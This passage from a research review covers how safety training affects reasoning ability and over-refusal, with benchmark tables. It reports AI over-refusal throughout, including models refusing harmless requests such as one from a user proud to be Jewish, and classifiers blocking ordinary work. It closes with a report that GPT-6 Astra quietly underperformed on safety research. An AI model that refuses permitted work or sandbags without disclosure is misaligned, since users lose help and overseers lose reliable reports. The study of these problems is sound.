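| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% | 98.8% → 91.2% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% | 100% → 100% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% | 95.6% → 97.2% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 61% | 91.6% → 82.0% |

DGR reduces the tax but leaves 8 to 16 points of it, and using it with DirectRefusal makes the model somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks. The scores need careful interpretation because the 5,000-token limit on answers probably cut off some of s1.1-7B's reasoning. Before any safety training, the model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 fields, which is half the 57.4% scored by the chat model it was built from.

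To test the explanation, the researchers trained s1.1-7B on growing numbers of original DirectRefusal examples. Its answers to MATH500 problems became less like those it gave before this training, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. This is weak evidence, because a model that has got worse at mathematics for any reason will give different answers. In a better test, which used 600 examples throughout, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. But rewriting also replaces one fixed thought with hundreds of varied and probably longer ones, so variety or length could also explain the gain.

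Much of the safety training data may be unnecessary. Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. Xie and colleagues report no reasoning scores for the models trained on ten examples, so it is unclear whether using so few avoids the alignment tax.

### Having the model write its own

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, uses no outside data. They add an instruction to each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its own reasoning and refusal. It answers harmless prompts as usual. A separate safety model removes any unsafe answers, and the researchers train the original model on the rest without the added instruction.

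They justify this with an identity:

D_KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + D_KL(r ‖ p⁺)

Here p is the model's own distribution of answers to a prompt, and r is the distribution of the safety data, all of which passes the filter. α is the probability that one of the model's own answers passes, and p⁺ is the model's distribution restricted to answers that pass. For those answers p = αp⁺, which produces the extra term. The first term is the same for any safe data, and the second is zero only when the data follows p⁺. Training on the model's own safe answers therefore requires the smallest possible change in its distribution. ThinkSafe only approximates this for harmful prompts, because the added instruction shifts the distribution somewhat. A small change in distribution also doesn't guarantee a small loss in accuracy.

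The table shows average accuracy on AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 and GSM8K (school mathematics), with harmful answers on the HarmBench test in the last column.

| Model | Before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | Harmful answers, before → ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.95 | 40.62 | 39.86 | 43.97 | 68% → 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.87 | 63.98 | 60.93 | 64.39 | 53% → 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.47 | 74.29 | 73.93 | 77.18 | 38% → 10% |
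| Qwen3-8B | 76.08 | 77.98 | 78.68 | 78.42 | 35% → 9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.77 | 52.87 | 53.54 | 57.30 | 67% → 53% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 69.18 | 67.64 | 69.30 | 69.61 | 57% → 40% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.68 | 62.94 | 64.07 | 67.57 | 52% → 27% |

ThinkSafe never lowers scores by more than a point, so it comes close to removing the alignment tax on these models. The gains are less convincing, because nearly all of Qwen3-8B's comes from GPQA, where every safety method in the study, even DirectRefusal, raised the score by at least 7 points. Before safety training, Qwen3-8B scored lower on GPQA than the 4-billion-parameter model, so its baseline score is probably too low.

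The R1 models also remain fairly unsafe. On R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 cut harmful answers on HarmBench to 21%, compared with 27% for ThinkSafe. But it lowered reasoning accuracy by 3.2 points, so there is still a trade-off between safety and reasoning on that model.

DirectRefusal lowers scores by at most 4.7 points here, far less than the 31 points in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues trained every model in the table with LoRA, which probably explains much of the difference.

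### Changing fewer directions in the weights

LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them:

new weights = W + s × BA

W is a weight matrix, s is a constant, and B and A are thin matrices that the training adjusts. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share. At rank 1, the correction is a single column multiplied by a single row.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) proposes LoRA as a remedy for the loss of reasoning ability. In a 14-billion-parameter R1 model, full fine-tuning changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions. Earlier research suggests that one or a few directions control refusal, so most of those changes may be unnecessary and could damage reasoning.

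Researchers used LoRA to train R1 models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the dataset that produced the largest tax. At rank 1, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their reasoning accuracy stayed close to its original level. The 14-billion model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion model a little on AIME24, while the 7-billion model improved across the tests. LoRA therefore nearly removed the tax on these three models, even though they were trained on the same short refusals. The safety tests did not include jailbreaks.

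The researchers also offer a theory, using a linear model that first learns one task and then another. If the new task needs rank r₀ and LoRA uses a higher rank r, then

loss on the old task ≤ C × (r − r₀) / d

apart from a vanishing term. C is a constant, and d measures how many directions the old skill uses. Full fine-tuning forgets the old task entirely in this model, while LoRA does little harm if the old skill is spread over many directions. The theory assumes that the two tasks depend on separate, perpendicular parts of the input, which leaves out the most direct kind of conflict between safety and reasoning.

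It predicts that LoRA should work less well when the skill to protect is simpler. On Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, LoRA failed to give a good balance. In the continual-learning study by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, LoRA similarly made the tax worse on a Llama chat model.

LoRA is also sensitive to its settings. When Xie and colleagues used a compressed form of it to train s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data, the model became no safer. With the DGR version of the data and the same settings, 98.7% of answers were safe and reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 57.8% before training. Combining DGR with compressed LoRA therefore removed the tax on this model, while DGR with full fine-tuning did not.

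### Deciding before the chain of thought

Another approach exploits the fact that these models are safer when they don't reason. Jiang and colleagues forced R1 models to begin with an empty chain of thought and found that they gave safe answers more often than with their usual reasoning. The models seem to keep their ability to recognise harmful requests after reasoning training, but to override it in their chain of thought.

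*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called PreSafe. The researchers first record which requests a safe model refuses, for example the same model with its reasoning switched off, and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then add a temporary output to the reasoning model that estimates, from the model's internal state before it writes anything, whether it should refuse. Training pushes this estimate towards the classifier's prediction, while also teaching the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to answer harmless ones with full reasoning. They remove the extra output after training.

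The share of harmful requests that the 7-billion-parameter R1 model failed to refuse fell from 66.0% to 5.4% on StrongReject, and from 64.4% to 18.8% on a set of jailbreaks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the temporary output, reduced the jailbreak figure only to 53.6%.

Chen and colleagues measured safety on six models but reasoning on only two, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 models. Accuracy on AIME24, MATH500 and GPQA stayed about the same as in the original models. They generated only one answer per question, too few to rule out a loss of a few points, and their use of LoRA may partly explain why accuracy held up. Still, a model can evidently learn to refuse without any reasoning and keep reasoning well elsewhere, provided its training includes examples of both.

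### Reinforcement learning with protected reasoning

The most elaborate remedy is *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). It begins with a short round of fine-tuning on 100 examples of safety reasoning, then selects prompts that are moderately difficult for the model. The main stage is reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o grades answers to harmful requests on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether any of the text is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. The training also includes mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

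To protect reasoning, the method uses a variant of the gradient projection in the previous section. Here g_s is the gradient for safety and g_r is the gradient for the reasoning problems:

new safety gradient = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

This formula changes the safety gradient only when the two gradients conflict, whereas the earlier method always removed the shared component. To avoid removing too much of the safety gradient, the newer method chooses g_r using only the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety, so the skills most at risk may get the least protection.

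| R1 model | Average of five tests, before → after | LiveCodeBench (coding) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.94 → 47.39 | 13.25 → 13.86 | 41.41 → 40.02 |
| 7B | 65.50 → 64.82 | 39.76 → 33.73 | 48.62 → 50.41 |
| 14B | 73.35 → 73.84 | 50.00 → 51.20 | 67.65 → 64.55 |
| 671B | not reported | not reported | 86.63 → 85.29 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The averages support this for the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, and the 7-billion model lost only 0.68 points overall. But the 7-billion model solved ten fewer of the 166 coding problems, and the 14-billion model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. The MMLU drop is less likely to be due to chance, because MMLU has far more questions than the other tests. These results appear to come from a version of the method that also refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in a separate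 test.

Reinforcement learning may do more than the projection to preserve reasoning. Using a single reward for safe answers and no special protection, it lowered the three smaller models' scores by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points, far less than full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal reduced scores in the earlier studies. Removing the projection from SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's coding score by 1.2 points, while removing the mathematics and coding problems lowered it by 3.6. The only capability score reported before and after training for the full-size R1, which has 671 billion parameters, is MMLU, so the effect on its mathematics and coding is unknown.

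## Does safety training make models refuse harmless requests?

Safety training can make a model less useful without reducing its reasoning ability, because the model starts to refuse requests that it should answer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3-8B, an open chat model from Meta. When a user asked for help with a website for debatable content and free speech, the model replied that it could not create such a site.

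Researchers use two rates to measure how well a model separates harmless requests from harmful ones:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests given an unsafe answer ÷ all harmful requests

Neither the harmful compliance rate nor the over-refusal rate means much alone, because a model can get the first to zero by refusing every request and the second to zero by answering every request.

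### Harmless requests that look harmful

Models rarely refuse ordinary requests, so researchers test them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 such prompts, written by hand, with 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others ask how to kill weeds, how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, or why Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait. It also has 200 harmful prompts that differ from the harmless ones by as few words as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person.

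*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) generated its test prompts automatically. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each one as five harmless requests. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe, and about 80,000 prompts remained after the vote. A hard subset contains the roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused.

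The voting models sometimes let a harmful prompt through. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed could be harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. The hard subset probably contains more than its share of these, since models are trained to refuse harmful prompts. Some of the refusals counted as errors in that subset may therefore be correct.

### Adding safety examples to the training data

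To test whether safety training causes over-refusal, researchers need to vary the training and hold the rest of the model constant. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) did this by fine-tuning the pretrained model LLaMA-7B on 20,000 general instructions plus between 0 and 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful request with a safe reply written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal.

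Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 safety examples started to make its replies less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. General test scores barely changed.

| Safety examples | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 | 30.17 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 | 34.17 |
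| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 | 30.83 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 | 33.00 |

BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions. The AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of answers that ChatGPT preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. None of the four scores fell by more than chance could explain.

Over-refusal did rise: with 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, the model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. The same training produced an alignment tax of about zero on the benchmarks but a large increase in refusals. BoolQ, OpenBookQA and PIQA could not have detected this increase because they score which of the given answers the model assigns the highest probability, so a model can't lose points by refusing.

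The refusal rate on XSTest overstates how often users would be refused, because its prompts were chosen to cause mistakes and the models in this experiment still answered ordinary instructions. Bianchi and colleagues trained with LoRA, which often limits forgetting, so full fine-tuning might have lowered benchmark scores more. They found similar patterns with LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B.

They suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that look harmful. Röttger and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they call lexical overfitting. If "killing" appears almost only in harmful requests during safety training, a model can learn to refuse any request that contains the word.

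### What comparisons between models can show

Early comparisons found large differences between models. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with its original system prompt, the instructions placed before each conversation. The model fully refused 38% of the harmless XSTest prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt it fully refused 14%, so much of the over-refusal came from the instructions rather than from training. Meta dropped the system prompt after criticism. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts and nearly all the harmful ones. Mistral-7B refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it fully complied with 64% of the harmful ones.

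Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the share of harmless requests a model refused and the share of harmful requests it refused, where 1 would mean that both shares put the models in the same order. They concluded that most models become safer by also refusing more harmless requests. GPT-3.5-turbo fits this pattern, because its over-refusal rate on the hard subset fell from 57.4% to 12.7% between its 2023 and 2024 releases, but the later release refused only 62% of harmful requests. Over-refusal also fell between Llama models, from 96% for Llama-2-70B to 3% for Llama-3.1-70B.

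In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas reported almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models (r = −0.032). If models simply traded one error for the other, the correlation would be strongly negative. The table shows OR-Bench results for five of the models.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
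| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

With only 21 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, but a link as strong as the one in the earlier study is very unlikely. Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, so a model that responded with safe advice looked less safe, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted only unsafe answers. The earlier correlation also uses the hard subset, on which Llama-3-8B refused 69.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 11.12% in the audit. Several models in the audit almost never gave unsafe answers, so their safety scores vary too little to show much correlation with over-refusal. The audit also includes small regional models, such as India's Airavata, which did badly on both measures.

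Neither correlation shows what safety training did to any one model. A model's error rates depend on how cautious it is and on how well it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. More caution raises over-refusal and lowers harmful compliance, while better judgement can lower both. If the 21 models differ enough in judgement, safety training could have raised over-refusal in all of them without producing a correlation between the two error rates. Qwen-2.5-7B and Airavata-7B also differ in their pretraining, instruction data and safety data, and the audit has no scores for either from before safety training. Bianchi and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because all its models share the same starting weights and general instructions.

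The audit does add evidence that models react to particular words. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

### Rewording the refusals in the training data

If models learn to refuse from surface features, the wording of the training examples should matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons that follow. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the replies in the safety examples. The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

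| Safety replies in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 71% and lowered safety by at most four points. For Mistral-7B, the share rose from 49% to 75%, with a slightly larger loss of safety. Resistance to jailbreaks stayed about the same in both models. The stock refusal probably led to refusals of harmless prompts because it fits every harmful request equally well, so a model can learn to produce it in response to an alarming word. Explaining why counterfeiting money is illegal requires the model to use more of the request's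 meaning.

Average scores on six general benchmarks differed by less than a point between the stock-refusal and reasons-only versions. On MMLU, removing the stock refusal lowered Llama's score from 52.34 to 46.53 but raised Mistral's from 46.55 to 50.89, so it is hard to attribute the changes to the wording. All these models had some safety training, so the scores compare ways of refusing and do not measure the full alignment tax.

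### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI changed the training goal itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The newer method scores the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a request could serve a good or a bad purpose. A detailed answer that would enable harm might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. Suggesting safe alternatives also raises the helpfulness score when the model can't answer at all.

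The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training, but otherwise identical. Human reviewers judged both models' answers to 2,000 requests related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

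Much of this gain may come from better refusals of malicious requests. When a reasoning model graded answers to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for harmless and ambiguous ones. The evidence on over-refusal is somewhat stronger in biology. On 620 prompts about biological risks, including harmless ones that looked dangerous, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. These helpfulness scores do not measure how many harmless requests each model refused.

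Safe completion can also make a model less helpful to professionals with legitimate questions. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with the older method, gave full technical details in response to a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework compound, but refused when the same question was worded more suspiciously. GPT-5 did not give the details even for the neutral wording, and instead pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist.

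### Refusals by current models

Developers report that over-refusal is now low or falling. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals.

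The older tests would probably miss a remaining problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as close to saturated, meaning current models make few mistakes on them. The measured refusal rate also depends heavily on the method. In the same study, searching for typical refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, but AI judges that assessed the whole reply put it at 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal phrase and then answers.

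A refusal can also come from a separate classifier that screens incoming requests. Of 7,664 prompts, both harmful and harmless, Claude Opus 5 refused 790 and the classifier blocked another 794. Of those 794, 517 came from sets labelled harmless. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity. It said the model's classifiers would still block some harmless uses, but less often than Fable 5's did at launch.

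### When a refusal looks like a lost ability

Such blocks can make a capable model score poorly. *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models. Some came from Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which can also block ordinary IT work. The middle column below counts every refusal as a failure.

| Model | Items refused | Score on all items | Score on answered items |
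|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 7.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 15.9% | 44.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 21.6% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 26.3% | 44.9% |

Across all 20 models in the study, 22.3% of usable answers passed. Fable 5 looks far worse than average if refusals count as failures and far better if they are excluded. Scoring only the answered items doesn't fully correct for refusals, because Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused some kinds of items more often than others.

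Medical tests show the same effect. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Fable 5 listed the right rare disease first in 0.36% of cases, while three other models did so in 20.9% to 27.7%. Safeguards had blocked nearly every question. On another medical test, 39 of the 305 blocked responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so the model was able to work on those problems. *EnigmaForge* (2026), which hides questions inside stories, reports that a filter blocked 585 of Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. The 14 that produced an answer scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

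A classifier does not change the model's weights, so the harmless requests it blocks don't count toward the alignment tax as defined here, even though blocking them inconveniences users. Setting its threshold means choosing how much inconvenience to accept for safety. Röttger and colleagues argue that some over-refusal is reasonable if it makes a model significantly safer on harmful requests.

Refusals that a model learns in training are harder to classify. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts, mostly harmless requests and their paraphrases, and found that models often accepted one wording and refused another. A model that answers one version still has the knowledge to answer the other. But no developer would choose to have a model answer a request in one wording and refuse it in another, so these refusals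 look more like poor judgement than deliberate caution. The study probably overstates the inconsistency, because its filters allowed paraphrases that differed noticeably in meaning and kept prompts with middling safety scores.

Researchers can count refusals and rescore a test without them, but a model can also underperform without refusing. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it, and the company did not find the exact cause.
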